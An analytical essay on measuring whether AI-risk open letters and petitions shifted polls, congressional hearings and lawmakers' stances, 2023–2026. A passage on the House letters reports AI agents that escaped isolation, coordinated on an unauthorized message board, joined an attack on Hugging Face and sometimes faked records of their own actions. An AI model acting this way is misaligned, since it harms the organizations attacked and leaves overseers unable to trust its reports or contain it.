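| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 36% (December 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
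| Quinnipiac University: very or somewhat concerned about own job | 24% (May 2023), 21% (April 2025), 30% (March 2026) |
| Existential Risk Observatory: names AI as a likely cause of extinction | 7% (December 2022), 12% (April 2023), 15% (April 2024), 24% (December 2025), 34% (second half of 2026) |

The largest jump in Pew's series, 14 points, came between December 2022 and August 2023 and is far too big to be sampling error. Both 2023 letters came out in that period, but so did GPT-4, and ChatGPT was two weeks old when the December interviews began. Pew has no data between the two dates, so there is no way to divide the 14 points among these causes.

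FLI's 2025 statement came out between Pew's last two waves, over which the share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI rose from 50% to 52%. The latest wave had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of ±1.8 points. If the 2025 wave was about as precise, the change could be anything from a fall of half a point to a rise of 4.5 points. This is consistent with the statement having no effect or with it having moved national opinion by a point or two. Pew's question is also about AI in daily life, not superintelligence, so it may be a poor measure of the statement's effect.

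Gallup's results would support a claim that FLI's campaign had an effect better than Pew's would, since the share saying that AI does more harm than good rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026. But the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 73% to 79%, and young adults moved most on both questions, so worries about work are a likelier explanation than a statement on superintelligence. An evaluator who had not chosen a main question in advance could pick Gallup to show a large change or Pew to show almost none.

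YouGov's question is the closest of these to the campaigns' subject. Its April 2023 poll of 20,810 people came shortly after the pause letter, so it can't serve as a baseline for measuring the letter's effect. Concern then fell ten points by late 2024, even though AI kept improving. If the letter raised concern about extinction, the increase may not have lasted. Concern rose six points between March and June 2025, just outside the 5.7-point margin for two polls of their size. None of the four campaigns launched during those months. If FLI had published its statement in April 2025 instead of October, it could have presented the rise as a success.

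The question may also pick up a general unease about technology. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. Many of them may have been thinking of AI, but this is so close to the 43% for AI that an evaluator should be careful about treating either figure as a measure of opinion about AI in particular.

The Observatory's series shows the steepest rise. Each figure comes from about 300 people, so the difference between two waves has a margin of error of roughly seven points, and the increases of nine and ten points in the last two waves are probably real. Participants come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and a commenter on one of the Observatory's studies pointed out that 74% of Prolific's unweighted users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory says that the 34% figure is not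 very meaningful on its own. It attributes the latest increase to faster progress in AI and to the "rogue AI summer" of 2026 and its media coverage, but like most such explanations, this is a guess based on timing.

Opinion can move quickly on a concrete issue while staying stable on AI in general. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose 12 points to 61% between the center's survey of February and March 2026 and its survey of June and July. The center found little change in Americans' broader views of AI over the same period.

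Looking only at the group a campaign targets would reduce the dilution. Team Human's creators have young audiences, so an evaluator might compare adults under 30 with everyone else. But young adults were already becoming more negative about AI before the launch. Gallup found that 27% of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also found rising concern among them. A comparison that ignored this trend would credit Team Human with several points of change it did not cause.

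### What exposure does in experiments

Experiments avoid dilution by showing the message to everyone in the treatment group, so they can detect effects that no national poll could.

The Existential Risk Observatory ran a before-and-after survey in April 2023, weeks after the pause letter. Each group of 50 Americans read an article or watched a video, and answered the same questions before and afterwards. The seven items included interviews on why labs must pause, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell on CNN and the psychologist Gary Marcus on CNBC, and Yudkowsky's essay in Time. Average concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Support for a six-month pause by the labs rose from 24% to 39%, and support for a government moratorium from 22% to 35%. After the CNN and CNBC interviews, 54% wanted the labs to pause. Support fell after one Fox News item.

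These are big changes, but the study probably overstates them. It had no control group, so the effect of answering the same questions twice within minutes can't be subtracted. Participants could also guess what the researchers hoped to hear. With 50 people in a group, a result of 54% has a margin of error of ±14 points, so the differences between news outlets mean little. The Observatory's two write-ups also give different numbers of participants, 300 and 350.

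*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people surveyed before and after a Harvard talk in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. People who attend such an event are already interested in the subject, so neither number is strong evidence of public opinion.

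Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three randomized experiments on Prolific in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

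The existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was 0.31 points and no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The experiments produced no consistent evidence for critics' argument that extinction warnings distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants rated the immediate harms as more likely than the existential ones whichever headlines they saw.

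Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether participants supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they signed it. The article's main text reports neither result, but the data are public, so somebody could check whether headlines about extinction made people more likely to sign.

None of these experiments randomized exposure to an actual open letter or its signers. Headlines are a reasonable substitute, because most people hear of a petition through news coverage, but they can't show whether famous names make a difference. A direct test would randomly assign people to see no letter, the letter without names, or the letter with names. Detecting a five-point effect of the text would take about 1,570 people per group, and detecting a further two-point effect of the names would take about 9,800 per group.

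### From a survey to the population

An effect of 15 points in an experiment doesn't mean that a campaign will move the country by 15 points. A rough estimate for the population is

national change ≈ share reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts

If the Observatory's 15-point increase in support for a pause were entirely real, a campaign that reached a fifth of the public would change national support by one point, assuming a third of the effect remained at the next poll. Detecting that change would again take 39,200 respondents per poll. The figures for reach and remaining effect are invented. Hoes and Gilardi's effect was 0.25 points on a five-point scale, so reaching a fifth of the public would move the national average by 0.05 points even if none of the effect faded. Detecting that would take about 9,000 people per poll if answers have a standard deviation of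 1.2, which is also an invented figure.

A campaign's reach is hard to estimate because experiments pay people to read a message, which campaigns can't do. Someone who scrolls past a headline about Team Human receives much less of the message than a participant on Prolific, and may see a rebuttal next to it. The people a campaign reaches also differ from survey participants. Many were already worried, so their concern can't rise as much, and many of those Team Human reaches are children or live outside the United States.

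The formula can also underestimate the campaign's effect. Some people see several videos over a few weeks, and others change their minds because a friend did, without ever seeing the petition. Knowing that many others have signed may have its own effect, which an experiment on isolated individuals would miss.

A field experiment comes closer to what a campaign does. CAIS could recruit a panel, invite a random half to watch one of the launch videos, and survey everyone a month later with a questionnaire on many subjects, so that nobody connects it to the video. If 30% of those invited watched the video and it moved them by five points, the difference between the halves would be 1.5 points, which takes about 17,400 people per half to detect. Paying people to watch could raise the share to 80% and reduce the number needed to about 2,450 per half. But the experiment would then measure the effect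 on paid viewers, which may be smaller or larger than the effect on Mark Rober fans who clicked on the video themselves.

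## Hearings, bills and lawmakers' positions

A congressional hearing happens once, so an evaluator can't project a trend from daily counts or enlarge the sample. The usual method is process tracing, which tests a causal claim by working out what evidence to expect under each rival explanation and then looking for it. If a petition led to the hearing, the committee's staff must have heard of the petition before they decided to hold the hearing. If a new AI model led to it, the invitations to witnesses will probably mention the model, and planning may have begun before the petition came out.

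### Four tests for a single case

Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, described four tests that differ in how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false.

A straw in the wind is evidence that is only slightly more likely if the claim is true, such as a senator on the committee having once met the petition's organizer. A hoop test looks for something that must exist if the claim is true, such as planning that started after the petition appeared. Failing it nearly rules out the claim, but passing it proves little, because most hearings follow some petition. A smoking gun is evidence that would be surprising unless the claim were true, such as a staff memo listing the petition as a reason for the hearing. Its absence means little, because staff rarely write down their reasons. A doubly decisive test would confirm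 the claim or rule it out. The committee's complete planning file might make that possible, but outsiders almost never see one.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how far each kind of evidence should move an evaluator. In this invented example, the evaluator starts with a 30% probability that a letter mattered to a hearing, and then finds a staff memo citing it. Such a memo is 40% likely to turn up if the letter mattered and 5% likely if it didn't:

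P(letter mattered, given the memo) = (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 77%

If the evaluator looks for a memo and finds none, the same formula lowers the estimate from 30% to 21%, a much smaller change. Every row of the table starts from 30%, and all the table's numbers are invented.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the letter mattered | Chance if it didn't | Probability after finding it | Probability after finding it absent |
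|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 45% | 36% | 24% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 89% | 2% |

The result depends heavily on the 5% in the smoking-gun row, which is easy to set too low. Staff collect whatever is in the news, so they may cite a famous open letter in the background section of a memo about a hearing they had already decided to hold. If that happens 20% of the time, finding the memo raises the probability only to 46%, instead of 77%. The evaluator should therefore check where in the memo the letter appears. If one aide copied from another's memo, the two should not be counted as independent evidence, which would raise the probability from 77% to 96%.

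A claim that a letter mattered to a hearing should specify how. The letter may have caused the hearing, or it may have affected the date, the witnesses or the questions senators asked. Evidence for one of these effects is often not evidence for the others, as the two best-known cases from 2023 show.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Seven weeks after newspapers reported the pause letter, Sam Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter.

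Senators asked the witnesses about the letter's proposed six-month pause. Altman answered that he preferred safety standards and outside audits, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. The exchange shows that senators knew of the letter, which would have to be true if the letter helped prompt the hearing. But it is only weak evidence that it did, because any Senate hearing on AI that spring would probably have touched on the most famous document in the debate.

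The date when planning began would be better evidence, and the subcommittee's staff would be the best people to ask for it. Senate rules normally require a committee to announce a hearing at least a week ahead, so staff must have been at work by 9 May, and arranging for the head of a company to testify usually takes longer than that. The claim could still be true if staff first wrote to OpenAI in April, but not if they wrote in early March.

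Other committees' calendars give a better idea of what would have happened without the letter. The Senate's homeland security committee and a House oversight subcommittee each held a hearing on AI on 8 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. That was two weeks before the date on the letter and six days before OpenAI released GPT-4.

ChatGPT also accounts for details of the May hearing that the letter doesn't. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a software imitation of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Altman was the natural witness for a hearing about ChatGPT, with or without the letter. GPT-4 came out two months before the hearing, and during the last two weeks of preparation, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and technology executives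 met with the White House.

The letter may still have influenced the witness list. Marcus was a well-known critic of the industry before he signed, so the subcommittee might have invited him anyway, but his invitation could show whether staff had the letter in mind. On the evidence so far, the letter probably affected a few questions, and a similar hearing would have happened without it, perhaps a little later.

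### The timing effect

A campaign has a timing effect when it brings forward something that would have happened anyway. Timing effects are easy to mistake for larger ones because the event follows the campaign and would not have happened on that day without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee has a 20% chance of holding its first AI hearing in any given month, and that a petition raises this to 40%. The average wait falls from five months to two and a half. After three months, the chance that the hearing has taken place is 49% without the petition and 78% with it, so an evaluator who checks then would report an effect of about 30 percentage points. After a year, the chances are 93% and nearly 100%, and the effect is seven points. The petition changed the monthly chance by the same amount in both cases, so the clearest way to report its effect is that it brought the hearing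 forward by two and a half months on average.

Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, published six months after the pause letter, credited the letter with helping to make it normal to voice deep fears about AI. The article also listed developments since the letter, including foreign regulators "from Europe to China" racing to finish their rules. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the letter. The letter can't have caused the proposal, though it could have affected how fast negotiators finished the law or what they put in it.

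When a campaign makes a law or hearing happen sooner, the benefit depends on what happens in the time gained. A safety law that takes effect six months early covers every model that companies release in those six months. A hearing held in May instead of July probably changes little, unless it leads senators to start drafting a bill sooner or takes place before an election that the later date would have missed.

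### The UK's summit announcement of June 2023

The British case looks stronger at first. CAIS published its extinction statement on 30 May 2023, and on 7 June Rishi Sunak's government announced that the UK would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. No major model came out between those dates.

Sunak also responded to the statement almost at once. He said that people would be concerned by reports that AI posed existential risks like pandemics or nuclear war, and that the government was looking "very carefully" at this. He added that he had met the heads of AI companies the week before, had discussed the subject with other leaders at the G7 summit in Hiroshima, and would raise it again on his coming visit to the United States. The government's account of the company meeting, held on 24 May, listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed, so Sunak was already talking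 about the statement's subject six days before CAIS published it.

The statement could have prompted the summit only if officials decided to hold one after 30 May. Eight days is a short time to decide to host a global event and sound out allies, though governments sometimes announce a summit before planning much of it. Sunak's trip to Washington explains the timing of the announcement at least as well, since he met President Biden on 8 June and would have wanted something to announce. An evaluator could use the UK's Freedom of Information Act to request the date of the earliest document proposing the summit. A date in mid-May would show that the statement did not prompt it.

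The summit and the CAIS statement may also share a cause. The three executives Sunak met on 24 May, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all signed the statement. If they told him in private what they were about to say in public, their concern could have led to both, and the summit might have followed even if CAIS had never published anything.

All of this followed from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had made AI a subject for prime ministers. In April the British government had already set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the kind of model that powers them. Sunak also had a national motive. Within days of the announcement, he said he wanted to make Britain the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

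There is clearer evidence that the CAIS statement influenced the summit's content. On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak quoted the statement in a speech explaining why governments should take extreme risks seriously. This is close to conclusive evidence that the statement helped him justify the summit's focus, but much weaker evidence about why he had called the summit five months earlier.

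The evidence that the pause letter led to the British process is weaker. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told Axios in September 2023 that he was "pretty hopeful" about the process as a way to slow AI down, but his hope is not evidence that the letter led to it. In the same article, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, argued that the letter had damaged its organizers' credibility with AI developers. If he was right, the letter could even have made the organizers less useful to a government that wanted those developers to take part.

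### The House letters of 2026

In August and September 2026, members of the House of Representatives wrote three letters to Speaker Mike Johnson explaining why they wanted action on AI.

The first came from Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) on 10 August, 13 days after Pacing the Frontier. Nineteen Democrats asked for hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, arguing that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organizations, that Anthropic had failed to detect the attacks for months, and that AI threatened millions of jobs. They did not mention Pacing the Frontier or any other petition, although the employees' letter was new and would have suited their argument.

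Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, drafted the second letter, which asked Johnson to keep the House in session until Congress advanced AI safeguards. *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported on 11 September that the letter was circulating, and linked it to warnings from current and former Anthropic researchers that week. The signers argued that they needed to address "catastrophic risk posed by advanced artificial intelligence". They cited large-scale cybersecurity breaches and the possible use of AI to develop biological or chemical weapons (NBC Palm Springs, *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Cancel Recess Over AI Safety Concerns*, 2026). By the time Liccardo sent the letter on 16 September, 107 Democrats had signed it (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026).

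The third letter, the only bipartisan one, came from seven Democrats and three Republicans, who asked Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to move quickly on AI bills. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* gives the fullest account of their evidence. Most of it came from a review of the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The reviewers found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have worked in isolation, traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated, agents successfully faked records of their own actions. The signers also cited disclosures by Anthropic and Meta.

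| Letter | Signers | Causes the signers named | Public petition named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar, 10 August | 19 Democrats | OpenAI and Anthropic hacking incidents, job losses | No |
| Liccardo, sent 16 September | 107 Democrats | Catastrophic risk, including cyber breaches and weapons | None in the published extracts |
| Beyer and Trahan, dated 15 September | 7 Democrats, 3 Republicans | The Hugging Face attack and the review of it, Anthropic and Meta incidents | None in the published extracts |

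The three totals add up to 136, but fewer lawmakers signed because some signed more than one letter. Lori Trahan and Ted Lieu signed both September letters, and Valerie Foushee signed the first and the third. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that the third letter was dated Tuesday, 15 September and released the next day.

The lawmakers' public statements come closer to naming a petition than the letters do. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) attributes the push to the Hugging Face attack and "subsequent warnings from leaders and researchers at prominent AI companies". Don Beyer, who led the third letter, gave the same two causes in a post that Common Dreams quoted. Pacing the Frontier was a warning from researchers at AI companies and appeared after the attack. But the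 phrase probably refers mainly to statements from the week before the press release: Coxon's posts, Evan Hubinger's reply that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and Dario Amodei's essay. Trahan's staff could say whether anyone also had the July letter in mind.

The lawmakers' failure to mention the petition is only weak evidence that it didn't influence them. Members of Congress writing to a reluctant Speaker will choose whatever they think is most persuasive, and a break-in is more persuasive than a list of names, so they might have left out a petition that had influenced them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that Pacing the Frontier influenced one of these letters, and that the lawmakers who signed the letter would name the petition 25% of the time if it did and 3% of the time if it didn't. Finding no mention would then lower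 the probability only to about 16%. Josh Gottheimer's endorsement, by contrast, named the petition.

Dates can rule out a campaign's influence more firmly than lawmakers' silence about it can. According to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), a bill to let the government shut down or restrict dangerous AI models was public by 23 July. That was two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face and five days before the employees' letter, Pacing the Frontier, so the letter fails the hoop test for the bill's introduction. It could still have helped the bill afterwards. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that encourages people to phone their representatives, cites the letter and its more than 1,300 signers. An evaluator could ask 5 Calls how many calls the page led to, and then ask House offices whether callers mentioned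 the letter.

Some of the signers were also committed well before September. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, who both signed the bipartisan letter, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which would require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The bill put into legislative text one part of a broader draft the two had released earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. On 1 September, a week before Coxon resigned, Trahan was urging the House Energy and Commerce Committee to take it up (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). Had they not signed the letter, the two would have gone on pressing for the bill. The events of September at most gave them a better moment to do so, which would be a timing effect.

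The attack may not have been the only influence on the other members either. OpenAI urged a number of congressional offices to act on 9 September, according to a Punchbowl News report that IAPP relayed. Advocacy groups were also writing to Congress. Public Citizen's open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, called for an investigation. An office that received a company's call, an advocacy group's letter and constituents' messages in the same week may not know which one persuaded its member.

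The Next Web observed in August that every fact Congress was then asking about had come from a blog post by the company responsible, which supports the incidents as the main cause. By its count, the response at that point included two Senate letters and three House letters, but no hearing or subpoena.

None of the three letters got what its signers asked for in September. Johnson told CNN that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China" (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). He then canceled the last day of votes, so the recess that members wanted to stop began a day early. The House would not return until after the midterms (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). An evaluator would record a large change in lawmakers' positions that month but no change in votes on AI rules.

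### Do messages from constituents change votes?

Process tracing can show whether a petition played a part in one decision, but not whether pressure from constituents generally works. Team Human's organizers assume it does when they ask signers for a postal code. Political scientists have tested this assumption in US state legislatures, where they can randomize which lawmakers hear from constituents.

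*Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Bergan 2009) describes an experiment conducted with groups campaigning for a smoke-free workplace law in New Hampshire. Randomly selected state legislators received emails from constituents who supported the bill, and the others did not. The emails substantially influenced how legislators voted.

*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) tested the effect of phone calls to Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. Legislators whose constituents called were about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. But Michigan has only 148 state legislators. Even with all of them split into two equal groups, a simple comparison would usually detect a difference only if it were about 23 points or more, assuming half of them support the bill. Adjusting for party and past votes makes such an experiment more precise, but a study this small will tend to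 exaggerate any effect it detects.

Legislators might respond to constituents because of pressure or because they learn what constituents want. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested the effect of information alone. They surveyed people across New Mexico about a proposed tax rebate and gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely to vote the way most of their constituents wanted. A petition gives a lawmaker worse information than a survey because it shows how many people in the district cared enough to sign, but not what the rest think.

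*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures that found no effect from an advocacy group's lobbying. Lobbyists are not constituents, so this doesn't contradict the Michigan result, but it is a reason not to assume that every kind of contact with a lawmaker's office works.

AI petitions probably have a smaller effect than these studies found, for several reasons. Signing takes less effort than phoning, and lawmakers know it. State legislators hear from few people, while a House office gets thousands of messages. The smoking and bullying bills were also less prominent than AI was in autumn 2026, when most members had already heard a great deal about it. Constituents on the other side may call too. If the Michigan figure did carry over to Congress, a campaign that got constituents to call 50 randomly chosen members would gain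 about six votes, provided the Speaker allowed a vote.

### Petitions to the UK Parliament

The UK Parliament's petitions website has the clearest mechanical link between signatures and an official act. Petitions get a government response at 10,000 signatures and are considered for debate at 100,000. The Petitions Committee, a group of MPs, usually agrees to a debate, but it can decline if MPs have recently debated the subject. It can also choose petitions with fewer signatures for debate.

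Attribution is unusually easy here. The government would not have written its response without the 10,000 signatures, and the committee records which petition led to a debate. The evaluator therefore has something close to a doubly decisive test without needing internal documents.

These official acts are modest, however. Ministers often restate existing policy in their responses. Debates on petitions take place in Westminster Hall, a secondary chamber, where a minister has to reply but MPs can't amend a law. To claim that a petition changed policy, a campaigner still needs to show what happened after the debate, which involves all the difficulties described earlier.

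Signatures may also affect which MPs take part. The website publishes the number of signatures from each constituency, so MPs can see how many local people signed. *Online Activism and Dyadic Representation* (Blumenau, 2021) compared these counts with the record of who spoke and found that MPs were more likely to take part in a petition's debate when more of their constituents had signed it.

This is encouraging for organizers, but the signatures were not randomly distributed across constituencies. An MP who already cares about a subject may be more likely both to publicize the petition locally, which would raise the count, and to speak in the debate. Some subjects, such as fishing, also matter more to both voters and MPs in certain places. The result is only about speaking in a debate, which is much less risky for an MP than voting against the party. A petition that just reaches 100,000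 signatures averages 154 in each of the 650 constituencies, so a local group that collects 300 more could put its own MP near the top of the list.

AI risk campaigns have made little use of this system. In 2023 a petition asked the government to seek a global moratorium on AI development because of the risk of extinction. It appears to have closed far short of the 10,000 signatures that require a government response. A new petition might do much better after the events of 2026.

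Campaigners have instead gone to MPs directly, as ControlAI does with its statement for lawmakers. MPs held a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety in December 2025 after lobbying by PauseAI's British branch, which did not need a petition with 100,000 signatures to secure it. Several of the speakers had signed an open letter that the group organized in August, criticizing Google DeepMind over its safety commitments. Signing may have drawn them into the subject, or they may have signed and spoken because they were already worried. Comparing how often the signers mentioned AI in Parliament before and after August would help to distinguish these explanations, especially if the evaluator made the same comparison for similar MPs who never received the letter.

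## The Overton window

When no hearing or bill follows a petition, organizers can still say that it changed what politicians feel free to support. They usually say that it moved or widened the Overton window.

### Where the idea comes from

Joseph Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he wanted to explain to potential donors how a group that stays out of elections and has no vote on bills could still influence policy, according to the Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025). He ordered the policy options on an issue by how much government interference each involves. In the Mackinac Center's education example, the options range from no government policy on school attendance to federally controlled schools for every child. Politicians choose from a segment between these extremes because they risk losing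 votes if they go outside it. Overton's colleagues named this segment the Overton window after he died in 2003.

The commentator Joshua Treviño later added the scale people usually quote today, which runs from unthinkable through radical, acceptable, sensible and popular to policy. It describes how the public receives a given policy, while Overton's line orders policies by content. An evaluator needs both to test a claim about the window.

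Under the original theory, petitions do little to move the Overton window. The Mackinac Center says that politicians mostly follow the public, and that the window moves mainly through slow changes in values and norms. One of its examples is drunk driving. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, and the campaign for tough penalties in every state took decades. Overton's theory therefore makes it unlikely that an AI letter could move the window in a few weeks.

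### Why it is easy to claim and hard to test

The Overton window has no agreed unit of measurement. Writers have applied the term to men's footwear and the film *Cats* as well as to AI policy, and without a common unit there is no way to compare how far each window has moved.

Almost any later event also fits the claim that a petition moved the Overton window. Supporters can credit the petition with putting a pause on the agenda if Congress debates one, or with forcing the Speaker to respond if he rejects one. If nobody mentions a pause, they can say the window is still moving slowly.

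Six months after the 2023 pause letter came out, Axios reported that the organizers had lost the battle for a pause but might be winning a longer fight. Part of the evidence was the voluntary safety commitments the White House had got from technology companies. Yet Anthony Aguirre of FLI, who organized the letter, dismissed those commitments as "not nearly up to the task". By then he had placed his hopes in the British summit, which Axios described as a subtle reframing of his original goal. If the goal can change afterwards, a campaign can always be called a success.

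### A procedure that could give a negative answer

The evaluator can make the claim testable by writing down a ladder of positions and recording who takes each one, and when.

| Position | What somebody has to say for it to count |
|---|---|
| Study | Governments or companies should research or monitor severe AI risks |
| Test | The law should require safety tests or audits |
| Prepare | Governments or companies should build the tools and agreements needed to slow AI development later |
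| Pause | Developers should stop training more powerful systems for a time |
| Ban | The law should prohibit superintelligence |

The wording of each entry matters. Because "Test" requires a legal obligation, a company that volunteers for outside audits doesn't count.

Next, the evaluator chooses a fixed list of people and institutions to follow. It could include all 535 members of Congress, the White House, both parties' platforms, the six largest AI companies and the editorial boards of ten newspapers. A fixed list is important because people now talk about AI far more than they did in 2023. In a hypothetical example, if 5 of 50 public statements on AI risk supported a pause in 2023 and 40 of 400 did in 2026, the number of supporting statements would have grown eightfold while their share stayed at 10 percent.

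For each position, coders record whether the person supports it, opposes it or has said nothing. They shouldn't record only the highest rung reached, because someone who supports a higher rung may not support the ones below it. For example, a company could accept a ban on superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, and keep training its next model, whereas a pause would cost it money immediately. If many people support a ban but oppose a pause, the evaluator should report the two separately instead of describing a single window.

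Two people then code every statement independently, preferably from copies without dates or references to petitions, so that they can't tell which statements came after the launch. Raw agreement flatters them, because two coders who mostly choose "Test" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

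If raters agree on 82% of statements and chance alone would give 40%, kappa is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70. That is usable but leaves real doubt about individual statements.

Before launch, the evaluator also writes down what would count as no shift. For a campaign that demands a pause, the rule might be that the window has not moved if, after six months, the net gain in members of Congress who support a pause is less than 16 (3% of Congress), or if all the new supporters come from a caucus that already favored one. Headlines, hearings and denunciations don't count. The numbers are arbitrary, but setting them in advance matters much more than choosing them well.

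The second half of that rule is needed because counting supporters measures the window only indirectly. Bernie Sanders can support policies that would end the careers of many of his colleagues, so his support is weak evidence of where the window's edge is for them. It is more informative to measure how close to the political center the support extends. Coders can also record how opponents respond. Mike Johnson objected that regulation would lose the race to China, and politicians usually respond with arguments like this when an idea is inside the window. Mockery would suggest that the idea is still outside it.

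### Positions from 2023 to 2026

Nobody appears to have published a full count of this kind for AI. The table applies the ladder to some prominent cases, so it can show which positions gained notable supporters but not how many people hold them.

| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| February and May 2023 | OpenAI, in two posts on its website | Close to Prepare |
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, asked by senators about the pause letter | Rejects Pause, supports Test |
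| October 2025 | Public figures who signed FLI's statement, few of them in office | Ban |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Prepare |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, endorsing Pacing the Frontier | Prepare |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei, with Altman and Elon Musk agreeing | Prepare, and slow down now |
| 22 September 2026 | President Trump | Opposes Prepare, Pause and Ban |
| 23 September 2026 | Sanders and Greg Casar | Pause and Ban |
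| By 9 October 2026 | More than 70 British MPs and peers | Ban |
| November 2026 | Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat | Pause and Ban |

"Prepare" gained the most prominent support, though the idea was not new. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI said that the leading developers might eventually need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power used for new models. Its leaders suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) a collective agreement to limit how fast frontier AI advances each year. By September 2026 the heads of three competing companies agreed that the industry should pace itself. Amodei went beyond "Prepare". He argued, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026), that companies should deliberately pace their progress so that safety work can catch up. That is less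 than a pause, so an evaluator who had not planned for this position would have to misclassify it as either "Prepare" or a pause.

The companies changed their conduct less than their statements. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that OpenAI halted its biggest training run for a few weeks over Astra's hacking ability, but later released the model even though outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Coders should record what a company advocates separately from what it does.

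In July 2026, the organizers of Pacing the Frontier wanted signatures from as many employees as possible. They asked only for the means to slow down later, and thezvi credited part of their success to their choice of "pacing" over older terms such as pause, slowdown or shutdown. Their caution suggests that many people inside the companies would still not support an outright pause, more than three years after FLI's letter.

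Calls for a ban spread from private citizens to legislators, but not very far toward the political center. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The British group makes up about 5% of the two houses of Parliament. Under the sample rule above, the American supporters in the table would not count as a shift.

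The White House's position has hardly changed. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers choose whether to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Because sharing is voluntary, the order falls short of "Test". The company accord he signed in September is also voluntary. At the United Nations on 22 September, he said, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

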